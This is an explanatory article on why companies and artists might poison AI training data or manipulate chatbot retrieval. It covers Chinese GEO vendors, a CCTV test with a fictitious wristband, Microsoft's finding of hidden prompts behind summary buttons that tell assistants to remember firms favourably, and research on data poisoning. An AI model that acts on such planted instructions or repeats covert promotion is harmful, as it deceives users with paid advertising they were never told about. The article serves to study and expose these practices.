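# Economic incentives to poison AI training data: search optimisation, covert product placement and artists' resistance

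## How web content reaches AI models and why someone might corrupt it

Training-data poisoning means publishing or altering content so that an AI model trained on it behaves as the publisher wants, or works worse. It is possible because the models behind chatbots and image generators learn largely from material that developers copy from the public web, where almost anyone can publish. Security researchers treat it as a kind of attack, but the motive can also be economic. A company might poison training data to make chatbots recommend its products or put customers off a competitor. An artist might do it to spoil pictures that AI developers take without permission. People disagree about how strong these incentives are, partly because they use "poisoning" for several things. A web page can enter an AI product by more than one route, and the routes differ in speed and in how many users they reach.

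### From web page to trained model

A language model is a program that learns to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, it processes trillions of tokens, mostly from web pages. Programs called crawlers collect these pages by following links across the web and saving copies of what they find. Many developers start from Common Crawl, which the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as a non-profit snapshot of the web containing billions of pages.

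Commercial developers rarely publish what they do with those pages next. But the Allen Institute for AI published nearly everything about its Olmo 3 models, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports how many documents were left after each step. The team began with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl. The first filters removed sites on a blocklist of spam and adult content, pages that were very short or very long, pages full of symbols, repetition or stock spam phrases, and pages not in English. That left 38.8 billion. The team then removed exact and near copies, and cut long passages that recurred from page to page, which brought the total to 9.7 billion. A classifier, a small model that scores text, sorted the remaining pages by topic and quality. The team dropped low-scoring pages and repeated the best ones up to seven times. The final mix held 3.15 billion web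 documents, which supplied about three quarters of its tokens.

The last number is about 1.2 percent of the first. The inclusion probability, the chance that text planted on a web page ends up in a finished training set, was probably higher than that for an ordinary, well-written page and lower for one that looked like spam. The 1.2 percent figure is low partly because Common Crawl visits the same page many times and the first number counts every visit, so much of the loss consists of extra copies of pages that survived. Removing duplicates also reduces a thousand identical copies of a planted page to roughly one. For academic PDFs, the team filtered out marketing text directly by dropping files in which spam and search-optimisation keywords made up more than 0.4 percent of the words.

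Other developers follow a similar order. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a pipeline that ran Common Crawl data up to October 2025 through a blocklist, a language filter, a classifier for prohibited content, deduplication and finally two models that assess quality.

After pretraining, developers train the model in smaller stages on material they choose more closely. In one of these, which the Olmo team calls midtraining, Ettinger and colleagues used synthetic questions and answers made from Reddit posts (5.9 percent of the tokens) and Wikipedia (3 percent). Some user-generated content, meaning text that the public adds to such sites, therefore reached the model in rewritten form. Later, fine-tuning uses smaller, chosen data to shape how the model answers. In Olmo 3, this data included model-written examples of reasoning, pairs of better and worse answers, and problems with answers that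 a program can check. An outsider who runs a website has little direct access to that stage.

This process takes months. Training the larger Olmo 3 model on a cluster of 1,024 high-end chips took about 47 days for pretraining and the stages just after it, then about nine more for fine-tuning. The newest web pages in the training data were almost a year old when the team published its account, and the copy of Wikipedia used in pretraining dated from March 2023.

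Commercial models have slightly more recent training data. Their developers publish a knowledge cutoff, the date at which that data ends. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Chat* gives 31 August 2025 for the GPT-5.2 model used in ChatGPT, and TestingCatalog (2025) reported its launch on 11 December. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* puts the end of Claude Fable 5's data in January 2026; Anthropic released the model on 9 June, according to a company notice that Willison (2026) quoted. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a cutoff of 30 April 2026 for that model, and LLM Reference's *GPT-6 Models by OpenAI* (2026) dates its introduction to 3 September, about four months later. A publisher can therefore expect to wait at least three to five months for new text to reach a released model, and longer if the text goes online well before the cutoff.

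### Retrieval and stored memory

Chatbots also look things up through retrieval. A search system finds web pages that match the user's question and adds their text to the question in the model's input, and the model uses both to write its answer. Retrieval doesn't change the model, so a page affects an answer only if the search system finds it when the user asks that question.

OpenAI runs separate crawlers for training and search. GPTBot collects pages that may go into training, OAI-SearchBot collects pages for ChatGPT's search feature, and a program called ChatGPT-User can visit a page live when a user asks a question. A site owner can admit the search crawler and refuse the training crawler. specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers* (2026) lists a similar pair for Anthropic. If a site admits both GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, however, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both purposes.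 The same planted page can therefore alter this week's answers through retrieval and, if it gets past the filters, next year's model through training.

Companies can also try to influence an individual user's assistant through its memory. Many assistants keep notes from one conversation, such as a preference for short answers, and add them to later ones. Microsoft (2026) found companies using these notes to promote themselves. A web page offers a button that promises an AI summary. Clicking it opens the visitor's own assistant with a prefilled request, which asks for the summary but also tells the assistant to remember the company favourably. Over 60 days of watching AI-related links in email traffic, Microsoft's researchers identified 50 distinct requests of this kind from 31 companies. All were real businesses rather than criminal groups, and they included health and finance firms. These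 figures count attempts, not successes. Microsoft adds that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. A successful attempt affects only one user, but it can last until that user finds and deletes the note.

Image generators learn to produce pictures from words by training on pictures paired with captions. The caption is often the short description that a web page's author attached to the picture. Developers collect these pairs in bulk and discard many whose captions match the pictures poorly. Anyone with a modest collection of one artist's work can also fine-tune an existing model to imitate that artist. Image generators usually rely less on looking things up than chatbots do, so a person who wants to change what they produce mostly has to do it through the training data.

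### Telling poisoning from retrieval manipulation

Retrieval manipulation means planting or altering pages to change the answers of a model that looks them up, without changing the model itself. Both this and training-data poisoning overlap with generative engine optimisation (GEO), the legal and fast-growing trade of getting brands mentioned or cited in AI answers, by honest or deceptive means. A manufacturer that puts accurate specifications on a page that crawlers can read is doing ordinary optimisation and corrupts nothing, but one that publishes a "best of" list with itself in first place is harder to classify. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews, in *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), that the same act "might be poisoning, or it might be a brand campaign", depending on one's perspective.

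Ford's remark is fair as a comment on honesty, but it doesn't address how the content reaches the model, which determines what the publisher gains. Covert product placement is the promotion of a product in a model's output when the user isn't told that someone arranged it. It can happen through training, retrieval or memory.

If a model's answer changes within hours of a page going up, retraining cannot be the cause, since even the fine-tuning of Olmo 3 took more than a week and commercial models appear months after their training data ends. A slower change proves little about the cause, because a search system may take weeks to pick up a page and may then keep it for years. To show that training was responsible, someone would have to ask the model the same question with web search switched off and compare its answer with that of a model that had not trained on the page.

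The best-known case is not an example of training-data poisoning. In early 2026 Thomas Germain, a BBC technology journalist, spent 20 minutes writing an article for his personal website about the technology reporters who were best at eating hot dogs. He invented a championship in South Dakota and ranked himself first. Within 24 hours ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and the AI Overviews at the top of Google's search results were repeating the story, while Anthropic's Claude did not. Some answers included a note that the article might be a joke. Germain then added a line saying it was not satire, and for a time the chatbots seemed to treat it more seriously.

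The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) quoted this account in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, introducing it with the words "All it takes to poison AI training data is to create a website". The experiment does not support that claim, because ChatGPT was most likely running GPT-5.2, whose training data ended in August 2025, months before the article existed. Landymore, in *It’s Comically Easy to Trick ChatGPT Into Saying Things About People*, correctly explains that the trick works on what chatbots look up when their training data holds no answer. Germain had picked a subject nobody else had written about.

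Later events are also consistent with retrieval. In *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, an interview with Pierre-Louis, Germain discussed a Business Insider reporter who published a rival article naming herself champion but failed to displace him. He attributed this to his BBC story and several blog posts, which had by then repeated his name and given his version more weight in search. He had also published a page about traffic police who excel at hula-hooping. When Pierre-Louis searched for the topic during the interview, Google's overview named the officers he had invented.

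A second case shows the same confusion of terms. In June 2026 members of a Reddit group devoted to poisoning AI falsely posted that Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June, and for a while DuckDuckGo's AI search feature presented this as fact. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, titled its incident summary *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026). But the false answer appeared within the same month and, according to a report in the AI Incident Database, cited two websites as sources. Both facts suggest that the search feature retrieved the claim from the web rather than learning it in training. The group wanted to corrupt what models learn, but its best-known success did not change the underlying model.

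### Motives and the break-even condition

The most obvious motive is to sell products. Moderators of a Reddit biohacking forum told 404 Media that sellers of peptides and hormone treatments were covertly spamming the forum so that chatbots would pick up their posts (*Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*).

The same methods can damage a rival. A technologist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, listed "destroying somebody's reputation" among the possible abuses, according to BGR's *You Can Easily Trick AI Chatbots Like ChatGPT And Gemini*. A Minnesota solar company sued Google for defamation, Landymore writes, after AI Overviews wrongly reported that regulators were investigating it. That error was apparently an accident, but a competitor could try to cause a similar one deliberately.

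Some creators instead want to deter developers from training on their work without a licence. If enough of the pictures or text that a developer takes without permission harms the model, the developer may prefer to pay for a licence or leave the work alone. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes a loose movement of this kind, including artists who treat their images with a tool called Nightshade before posting them. A seller can choose whichever route is cheapest, but manipulating retrieval would not serve these creators' aim because it leaves the trained model intact.

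For all of these people, poisoning pays when

p × V × d > C + F

where p is the chance of success, V is the value of success, d is a discount for delay (1 if the benefit comes at once, less if it comes later), C is the cost of the attempt and F is the expected penalty, meaning the chance of punishment times its size. With training data, p is a product of several chances: the text has to enter the training set, it has to change what the model learns, and the change has to survive fine-tuning. V depends on how long the model stays in use. OpenAI has already deprecated GPT-5.2 Chat, less than a year after its launch, so a preference planted in that model alone would have had only months to earn its cost back.

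In an example with invented numbers, a maker of standing desks would earn an extra $40,000 if a widely used chatbot came to favour its desks. The firm puts its chance of achieving this through training data at 5 percent, and it values a dollar earned after the delay at 90 cents today. The left side is then 0.05 × $40,000 × 0.9, or $1,800. Writing and placing the text costs $1,000, and a 2 percent chance of losing $30,000 in fines and lost business adds $600, so the right side is $1,600. The firm would gain $200 on average. If the chance of success were 4 percent, the left side would be $1,440 and the firm would lose money on average. The break-even chance is about 4.4 percent, and the firm would have great difficulty telling whether its actual chance was 4 percent or 5.

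Passing this threshold is also not enough to justify poisoning when a seller has one budget to spend. If the same $1,000 spent on advertising or on a page aimed at retrieval would bring in more than $200 net, the desk maker would earn more by spending it there. An artist has fewer alternatives, but V is harder to estimate. It consists of licence fees or of work that developers don't take, and much of the benefit goes to other artists who never altered an image.

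## The case that selling products is a strong motive

The desk maker in the example had to guess what a recommendation was worth and its chances of getting one. People who think sellers have a strong motive to poison AI would estimate both as high and the cost as low. They argue that shoppers buy what chatbots recommend, that anyone can write the pages chatbots learn from or look up, and that people have tried to fake good search rankings wherever those rankings earned money.

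Surveys give the first premise some support. Observer's *How A.I. Is Changing Black Friday Shopping Forever* (2025) cites a Mastercard survey in which about 61 percent of Generation Z and 57 percent of millennials already used AI tools to shop. Shoppers may also be less guarded with a chatbot than with an advertisement. Digiday's *WTF is AI poisoning?* mentions a study in which only 8 percent of people double-checked facts in AI search answers. But "using AI to shop" can mean anything from comparing prices to placing an order, and *Frontiers: ChatGPT Referrals to E-Commerce Websites* (Kaiser and Schulze, 2026) cites an estimate that only 2.1 percent of ChatGPT conversations involve a product that someone could buy.

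The usual evidence for the second premise is Thomas Germain's invented hot-dog championship. Germain told Pierre-Louis that the same thing was happening "on a massive scale" and that he had found companies doing it. According to Futurism, Lily Ray, who leads search research at the marketing agency Amsive, considers chatbots "much easier" to trick than Google was two or three years ago.

### The analogy with search spam

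The third premise rests on history. Google ranks a page partly by the links that lead to it, so people began to buy and sell links once a high ranking brought in customers. In February 2011 The New York Times reported that the department store J.C. Penney had ranked first on Google for searches such as "dresses" and "bedding" for months, including the Christmas season. Someone had paid for links to its site from about 2,000 pages, many on unrelated subjects. The company denied authorising the links and dismissed its search consultants. Google pushed the store down to around 70th place for some searches within hours, but only after the Christmas season had ended.

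*GEOHunter* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares a Chinese GEO operation with earlier measurements of Chinese search spam. In the earlier measurements, ordinary goods and services made up at most a fifth of what the spam promoted, and most of the rest was gambling, counterfeit goods and unlicensed pharmacies. In the GEO operation, ordinary goods and services accounted for 96 percent of the articles promoting lesser-known brands.

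The difference is probably due to how much work each method takes. A search spammer usually has to build websites or break into them, link them together, and then persuade the visitors who click. A GEO firm only has to get a chatbot to retrieve its article, which it can publish on a platform that the search system already favours. In this respect the motive is stronger than the analogy implies, because manipulation has become easier and more respectable firms are willing to pay for it.

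The analogy with search spam fails in two other ways. First, a spammer could check its ranking every morning and count the visitors it brought, but a chatbot's answers vary. When Tang and colleagues asked the same chatbot the same question three times, the answers consistently named or omitted a given brand in only 71 percent of cases. A shopper may also act on an answer without clicking, so the seller can't easily tell what it got for its money. Second, new links affected Google's rankings within days or weeks, much as new pages affect the answers of a chatbot with web search. Nothing in the history of search spam resembles paying for text now in the hope that a model released next year will have learned from it. The analogy is therefore good evidence that sellers will manipulate retrieval, but much weaker evidence that they will poison training data.

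### The Apollo-9 wristband

The fullest public demonstration comes from China, where the state broadcaster CCTV airs a programme on dishonest business practices every 15 March, World Consumer Rights Day. The 2026 programme covered GEO, and Huanqiu's *3·15晚会丨AI大模型遭“投毒”?* carries CCTV's own account of the test.

An industry insider bought a generative engine optimisation (GEO) program on a shopping site, invented a fitness wristband called the Apollo-9 and typed its imaginary features into the program. The program wrote more than ten promotional articles, with fake customer feedback and scores, and posted two of them to accounts the insider had prepared. Two hours later, the insider asked a chatbot about the Apollo-9. The chatbot praised the wristband's "quantum entanglement sensing" and "black hole-level" battery and suggested it for older people. It listed an article published that morning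 as its source.

The first test repeated Germain's trick, since the question named a product that nobody else had written about. The second test was harder because the question asked for a good health wristband without naming one. Before asking it, the insider spent three days publishing 11 articles disguised as expert reviews, industry rankings and a user's review. Two chatbots put the Apollo-9 near the top of their lists, among real products. CCTV did not say how many other chatbots left it out. Some users were still getting the recommendation a day after the broadcast, though most chatbots had corrected it within days, according to The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026).

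The two-hour delay and the listed source show that this was retrieval manipulation, not training-data poisoning, although Chinese coverage calls all this "poisoning" and The Star calls it "data poisoning". Lian Yunbo, who heads an AI centre at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, warned in Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026) against putting the two practices "in the same basket".

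The people who sold these services spoke openly to CCTV's reporter. One, whom the programme identified only as Wang, claimed to have served more than 200 clients in a year and to be able to get a client into the top three on any platform. Another, Cheng, said that users trust the answers because they don't know they are reading an advertisement. Li, who runs the company behind the program in the test, used the word "poison" freely. "Every business loves it," Li said, in China Media Project's translation, and each hopes that the others won't use it. Li pointed out that a chatbot names five phone brands, or ten at most, and argued that a phone maker, which may spend over 100 million yuan (about $14.5 million) a year on advertising, has good reason to spend a few million on poison.

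All of them were selling a service, so their claims of success deserve little weight, but their accounts of what clients ask for are more reliable.

### Clients, prices and the size of the trade

Tang and colleagues provide a check from outside the industry. They ordered two articles about a fictitious company from a commercial GEO vendor and noted which accounts published them. They then searched three Chinese platforms for other accounts that promoted the same clients in the same coordinated way, and repeated the search with each new client's name. They found 1,985 accounts and 466,357 articles that appeared to be paid promotion. Except for the two articles they had bought, they inferred payment from patterns such as identical titles and several accounts posting about one obscure brand on the same day. A human checker agreed with the labels on 89 percent of a small sample.

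Almost nobody reads these accounts. On Bilibili, a video site that also hosts articles, the median account in the network had nine followers, and most of the accounts published a promotional article as their first post. The articles were evidently meant for search engines and chatbots. Their most common format changed to suit this purpose. Ranked lists and "which brand is best?" articles rose from 16 percent of the network's promotion on Bilibili in 2024 to 57 percent in 2025, as Chinese chatbots were adding web search.

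Among lesser-known brands, consumer goods made up 36 percent of the promotion, followed by health products (17 percent), finance (14 percent), and beauty and education (13 percent each). Wang Dingtao, an official of a digital-culture industry association, told Beijing Youth Daily that many buyers are small or new brands that can't afford to advertise on the big platforms and are unlikely to come up in a chatbot's answers unprompted. Makers of health products, cosmetics and therapeutic devices are especially keen, Wang said, because their margins are high and their industries have few settled standards.

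The entry price is low. Lv reports in *China's Annual CCTV Consumer Rights Show Uncovers AI Ad Tricks* that one vendor charged 3,600 yuan ($522) a quarter for each keyword and promised results within seven working days. China Media Project gives a range of 3,600 to 32,800 yuan for three months. Larger customers buy more. The Star describes a boiler maker in Qingdao that bought a six-month package and appeared at the top of several assistants' lists of recommended boilers while the package lasted.

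One campaign that Tang and colleagues traced gives a rough idea of what it costs to keep promoting a product for years. Between June 2024 and September 2026, 188 accounts published 1,185 articles naming a certain bicycle brand. Many of the articles called it the king in a supposedly traditional hierarchy of "one king and four queens", which Baidu's chatbot repeated in two of three attempts. Li told CCTV that websites charge a few tens of yuan to publish an article. At that rate, the campaign would have cost roughly $3,500 to $15,500, before the agency's fee.

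Estimates of the total market are much less reliable. The research firm iiMedia valued China's GEO market at 34.9 billion yuan ($5.1 billion) in 2025, up 67 percent in a year, and forecast 94.2 billion yuan for 2026, according to Lv. iiMedia put the world market at $11.3 billion in 2025 and expected it to reach $266.3 billion by 2030. Another firm, Global Info Research, expects only $7.3 billion by 2031, according to a summary of a magazine investigation published by Caixin Global. iiMedia's forecast is about 36 times as large, so the two firms are presumably counting different things, and neither figure separates deception from honest work on product pages. iiMedia's estimate for China also seems high compared with the vendors' own claims. A firm with 200 clients, each paying 50,000 yuan a quarter (a high price by these vendors' standards), would have revenue of 40 million yuan a year, and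 about 870 such firms would be needed to reach iiMedia's total for 2025.

The trade continued after the CCTV programme. In June 2026 Beijing Youth Daily's reporter found that exposure had made it better known and that vendors had changed their vocabulary. Those who used to offer to influence chatbots' answers now sold "source management" and greater "accuracy" in how models describe a brand. Tang and colleagues saw no fall in the number of Bilibili accounts publishing promotion each month, but titles promising a ranking fell from 50 percent of the network's promotion on Bilibili in December 2025 to 18 percent in September 2026. In early September the bicycle campaign switched within days to other formats, chiefly articles that warned readers that rankings and AI answers are misleading and then explained the brand's "real" standing.

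### Hidden notes, smears and investors

The best count of real attempts outside China comes from Microsoft, which reported in February 2026 that it had found more than 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. The prompts were hidden behind summary buttons on websites and targeted AI assistants' memory. The boldest inserted a whole sales pitch, and one of the companies sold security products. Free tools for adding such buttons to a website were available, and their makers advertised them as a growth hack.

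Microsoft's finding is weaker evidence of strong demand than people often take it to be, because a firm will make an attempt that costs almost nothing even if it expects very little in return. The finding does show that 31 real businesses were willing to deceive visitors to their own websites. Anyone who inspected the link could have caught them, so they can't have expected much of a penalty.

Sellers can also use these methods against each other. Li told CCTV that a client that can't raise its own position can still have a rival smeared. Jordan Parkes of the research company ZeroClick Labs told Digiday that competitors can't really push a brand down ChatGPT's lists but "can definitely trash your reputation". Charlie Terry, who runs a marketing agency, thinks this is far harder than people assume, at least against established brands, because chatbots combine reviews, news and many other sources.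 Paid smears are also hard to tell from honest bad reviews, which may be why the evidence consists mostly of warnings and offers. Neither CCTV nor Digiday documents a company that lost sales to such a smear.

The network published articles defending one of its clients, a stock-tipping firm that regulators had punished. When Tang and colleagues asked chatbots whether the firm was reliable, 19 of 25 answers still mentioned the penalty. This suggests that a damaging fact on the public record is hard to suppress. The test did not measure how well a damaging false claim, which has no such record behind it, would spread.

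The stakes may be highest in financial markets. According to Caixin Global's summary, an executive at a leading GEO company said that listed companies, their public-relations firms and GEO vendors now meet before financial results come out. The vendors find out what chatbots currently tell investors, then write material that favours the company's version and post it across sites that chatbots search, to play down bad news and sometimes to plant damaging information about competitors. They charge about 50,000 yuan a quarter, or 20,000 to 30,000 yuan a month, and guarantee that 80 to 90 percent of investors who ask a chatbot about the results will see the client's version.

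The sellers make that guarantee themselves, and nobody has published a test of it. But the price of 50,000 yuan is only 0.0005 percent of the value of a company worth 10 billion yuan, so even a tiny rise in the share price would leave shareholders better off overall. This is perhaps the strongest example of the motive, but it has almost nothing to do with training. A chatbot that answers questions about last week's results must be looking them up, because the model's training data ends months earlier.

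### What a recommendation is worth

Prices show what firms will pay for a recommendation, but it is harder to establish what they earn from one. The best independent evidence concerns ordinary visits from ChatGPT, where no one had manipulated the recommendations. Kaiser and Schulze analysed Google Analytics records from 973 online shops for the year to July 2025. In the last six months, ChatGPT sent the shops 4.15 million visits, which produced $6.08 million in sales, or about $1.47 per visit, compared with an average of $1.91 for all visits. After adjusting for differences between shops, devices and months, they found that visitors from ChatGPT were more likely to buy than people who had clicked on a social-media advertisement, but less likely than visitors from any other channel. The gap with unpaid search results was small and disappeared in some checks.

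The number of visits affected sales more than their quality did. ChatGPT supplied less than 0.2 percent of the shops' traffic, and over the full year it brought the average shop about $7,200 of its roughly $21 million in sales. It did better on sites selling complicated products such as industrial equipment, vehicles and financial services. Its visitors to those sites were more likely to buy than visitors from unpaid search, and its share of traffic was 4.6 times as high as on sites with simple products. The boiler maker's case is consistent with this, since a single order might recover the price of its package.

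Figures from the end of 2026 are more favourable to AI traffic. Search Engine Journal's *Cyber Monday AI Visits Converted 72% Better Than Other Traffic* (2026) reports Adobe data on American retail sites. On Cyber Monday, a visit from an AI service brought in 103 percent more revenue than other visits, compared with 35 percent more a year earlier, and the number of AI visits rose by 91 percent. For Black Friday, Adobe put the revenue advantage at 126 percent. About 18 months earlier, other visits had been worth more than twice as much as AI visits, according to etailment's *US-Black-Friday* (2026).

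But Adobe sells a GEO product, and it did not say what share of all visits came from AI. Another analytics company, Quantum Metric, found the opposite in the five days before Cyber Monday, when 3.01 percent of AI-referred visits ended in a purchase, against 3.82 percent of all visits (etailment's *KI-Shopping* (2026) reports both sets of figures). Shopify, which hosts online shops, counted 5.8 times as many AI-referred visits over the Black Friday weekend as in 2025 and 6.6 times as many orders, which suggests a modest rise in orders per visit. AI-referred shopping is clearly growing fast, but it is still disputed whether these visitors are now better customers than others.

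These figures allow a rough estimate of how many extra visits would cover the price of manipulation. Over the six months from February 2025, the average shop in Kaiser and Schulze's data received about 2,130 visits a quarter from ChatGPT. Assuming a shop keeps 30 cents of each dollar of sales, each visit is worth about 44 cents to it. To recover $522, the cheapest quarterly price for one keyword, the shop would need nearly 1,200 extra visits, an increase of more than 50% in its traffic from ChatGPT. If revenue per visit has since doubled, it would need about 600. A brand that goes from no mention to the top of a popular list might manage that, but it seems difficult for most keywords.

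The calculation is probably too pessimistic in one way, because shop records credit a sale to the last link the customer clicked. If someone learns of a brand from ChatGPT and later finds it through Google, the records credit Google. But none of these sources measures how many extra sales a planted recommendation produces, which is the number a buyer of GEO most needs.

Tang and colleagues come closest, though they counted mentions, not sales. They asked eight chatbots 14 shopping questions, each in a category where the network was running a long campaign. The answers named the network's client 52 percent of the time and the category's leading brand 68 percent of the time. That looks like a good result for obscure brands, though some also had genuine press coverage, and nobody knows how often the chatbots would have named them without the campaign. Results varied widely by category. At least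 79 percent of answers named the client in five categories, including exam preparation, but at most 17 percent did in four others, including cat food and air conditioners. Firms that had published more in the previous year were no more likely to appear. A firm that buys such a campaign cannot count on being named, and spending more does not seem to improve its chances.

### Whether these sellers are aiming at training

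More than a thousand articles for a single client and hidden instructions behind a helpful-looking button leave little doubt that ordinary companies will pay to influence chatbots and will deceive people to do it. It is less clear whether this makes them money. Of the 320 lesser-known brands that Tang and colleagues followed, 57 percent came back for at least three campaigns, which suggests that many were satisfied. But they may have been satisfied with appearing in chatbot answers, whether or not their sales rose. Wang Dingtao told Beijing Youth Daily that a vendor typically asks a chatbot about the brand before and after the work, and counts the work as delivered if the brand now appears. Clients have no comparable test for sales.

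In every case here where the route is known, the manipulation worked through retrieval or memory rather than training. A vendor that promises results in seven working days can't be waiting for a new model. Wang, the vendor with 200 clients, told CCTV that the chatbots' algorithms change every week, so clients have to keep publishing to keep their places. They probably wouldn't need to if their message were already fixed in the models. Caixin Global's summary cites Anthropic research on corrupted training data to support its warning about GEO, but the services it describes target what chatbots look up.

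The articles still stay online, where crawlers can collect them as training data. Lian Yunbo warned of a "synthetic consensus", in which chatbots retrieve and cite mass-produced promotion and later models train on it, making one client's copy look like agreement among many sources. Sellers could poison training data without intending to, and any influence they gained over future models would cost them nothing beyond the campaign they had bought to influence chatbots' current answers.

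## The case that sellers have little reason to target training data

Sceptics can accept that sellers will pay to influence chatbots but doubt that they will do it through training data. They argue that a seller must wait months for a new model, can't tell whether the planted material worked, loses much of the effect to filters and later training, and can reach the same customers more cheaply by other means. The argument depends on the difference between what a model learns in training and what it looks up when it answers. Lian Yunbo of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology told Beijing Youth Daily that models mostly don't form beliefs from planted material as people do. Planted material is more like doctored documents in a reference room, which steer the answer as the model writes it, so a seller who wants a better answer this month doesn't need to change the model.

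### Delay and uncertain results

Delay is a weaker reason not to target training data than it may seem. A firm that wants a 20 percent yearly return on its spending would value a sale one year away about 17 percent less than a sale today, and a boiler maker whose products sell for a decade could accept that. Delay matters more to a small shop that needs this quarter's sales to pay for next quarter's promotion. A developer may also retire a model within a year, though text that stays online can enter its successor's training data.

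Uncertainty about results is the bigger obstacle. Chatbots' recommendations vary even when nothing has changed, so a seller whose name appears more often this week may just be lucky. Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation*, put 50 commercial questions to an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model, 30 times each in one day, with web search on. They measured overlap as the number of brands two answers shared, divided by the number that appeared in either. Repeats of one question overlapped by 0.50 to 0.61. In a separate set of questions, small rewordings such as changing "best" to "top" cut the overlap to 0.29, and adding a detail such as a country cut it to about 0.14. *Invisible to the Machine* (2026), an audit of restaurant and bar recommendations, found even lower overlap between repeats, from 0.22 for Claude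 to 0.45 for Gemini. A second round two weeks later varied by about the same amount, so the differences came from chance, not from changes in the chatbots.

A seller could average out the random variation in a model's answers by asking enough questions enough times, but still couldn't show that training was responsible, because no outsider can train a second model without the planted text. If a new model does mention the brand more often, the cause might be the planted articles, some honest reviews or a change in the developer's methods. Retrieval gives much better feedback, since a vendor can show a client within hours that the client's page is among the sources. A vendor of training-data poisoning would have to wait months for a result, which would still be inconclusive.

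### Later training and brand preferences

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found that filters discard most planted comments before training, and that fine-tuning then removes much of any preference the remaining comments created.

Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, points to a further obstacle. Parikh asked 102 models to name a brand in each of 42 categories, and separately to recommend some brands and pick one. In 26 categories, the brand picked most often was not the one named most often. For example, the models most often named Nike but picked Brooks, and named Google but picked DuckDuckGo. Parikh then followed three open models through training. The largest consistent shift came in preference training, a form of fine-tuning that uses pairs of answers to train a model to favour the better one.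 That stage raised the models' probability of choosing the picked brand over the named one by 11 to 24 percentage points.

Yet the preference data contained almost nothing about brands. In 260,000 pairs used for two of the models, the answer judged better recommended the picked brand three times. Parikh suspects that the models' preference for certain brands comes from the other AI models that did the judging, and concludes that a brand will find a recommendation "hard to earn directly". Praise planted across the web might teach a model that a brand exists without making it recommend the brand.

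The same experiments also produced a result more encouraging for sellers. Before any fine-tuning, one model completed a sentence recommending a good browser with "Firefox" in 13 of 20 tries, but a sentence about a well-known browser with "Chrome" in 10 of 20. Pretraining had already linked Firefox with recommendations, and later training strengthened links of this kind. Parikh does not establish how a brand could create such a link for itself.

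### Retrieval and advertising as substitutes

The best-supported premise is that sellers have cheaper ways to influence AI answers. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (Tannenbaum, 2026) analysed 34,960 answers from OpenAI and Google models to questions that didn't name the brand being tracked. When neither the brand's name nor its website appeared in the recorded search, OpenAI's models mentioned the brand in 2.8 percent of answers and Google's in 3.8 percent. When the model cited the brand's own site, the figures were 49 and 58 percent. Tannenbaum's company sells GEO services, and brands that get cited are probably better known already. But the gap was still 40 to 49 percentage points when Tannenbaum compared repeats of the same question about the same brand. A seller doesn't need its own site either. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) reports that comments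 planted on public forums can sway AI research assistants without the models being trained on them.

Sellers can now also pay chatbot companies openly. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a US trial on 9 February, limited to logged-in adults on the free plan and the cheap Go plan. OpenAI labels the ads, separates them from the answer and says they don't influence the answer. Advertisers see total views and clicks but not conversations. Early buyers reportedly had to commit at least $200,000, at about $60 per thousand views (Workshop Digital's *What You Need To Know About ChatGPT Ads*). That shut out small firms until OpenAI opened self-service buying in May (聯合新聞網's *OpenAI年化營收怎麼算？*). By June advertisers were paying mostly by the click (PYMNTS's *OpenAI Touts Progress in 19-Week-Old Ad Business*, 2026). The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports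 that the ads run in 83 countries and have more than 100,000 advertisers, up from 20,000 in late August.

Google has shown ads in AI Mode, its conversational search, since May 2025. In October 2026 it extended them to ten more countries and, in the United States, to follow-up answers, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Expands Ads In AI Mode In More Countries*. In May Google began testing a format that comes very close to what covert sellers want. It places a product marked "Sponsored" in a list of recommendations written by the AI, with the AI's own explanation of why the product suits the user (Point.md, *Google начинает вставлять рекламу прямо в ответы на поисковый запрос*). Google's separate Gemini app had no ads in spring 2026, according to Android Central, and Anthropic advertises that Claude has none, according to Search Engine Journal.

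Open advertising clearly weakens the motive to poison training data. At the early price, an advertiser could spend $1,000 and immediately get nearly 17,000 views, with a count of the clicks. Its effect on covert placement in general is less clear. The ads are labelled as paid, and a covert seller wants the trust that people give to an unpaid recommendation. OpenAI's terms for the trial also kept ads away from health, mental health and politics. The Chinese network that Tang and colleagues traced promoted many health products, and a similar seller could not have bought space beside a health question in ChatGPT. Some agencies were also saying publicly in late August that they saw no results from the ads, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026).

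Covert promotion continued in search even when sellers could buy labelled ads. Google had been selling such ads for a decade when the paid links to J.C. Penney's site were discovered. Covert promotion in chatbots will probably also continue alongside labelled ads, but most of it will go through retrieval, where sellers can see whether it works.

### What a learned preference offers

Unlike a retrieved page, a preference learned in training doesn't depend on a page staying online, and it can affect answers the model gives without searching. It is unclear how often models answer shopping questions that way. In a small sample of real ChatGPT prompts, Tannenbaum found that 18 of 23 commercial requests triggered a search, compared with 2 of 55 requests for information. But when Parikh gave Claude Opus 5.5 access to web search and asked it for a recommendation in each of 42 categories, it never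 searched.

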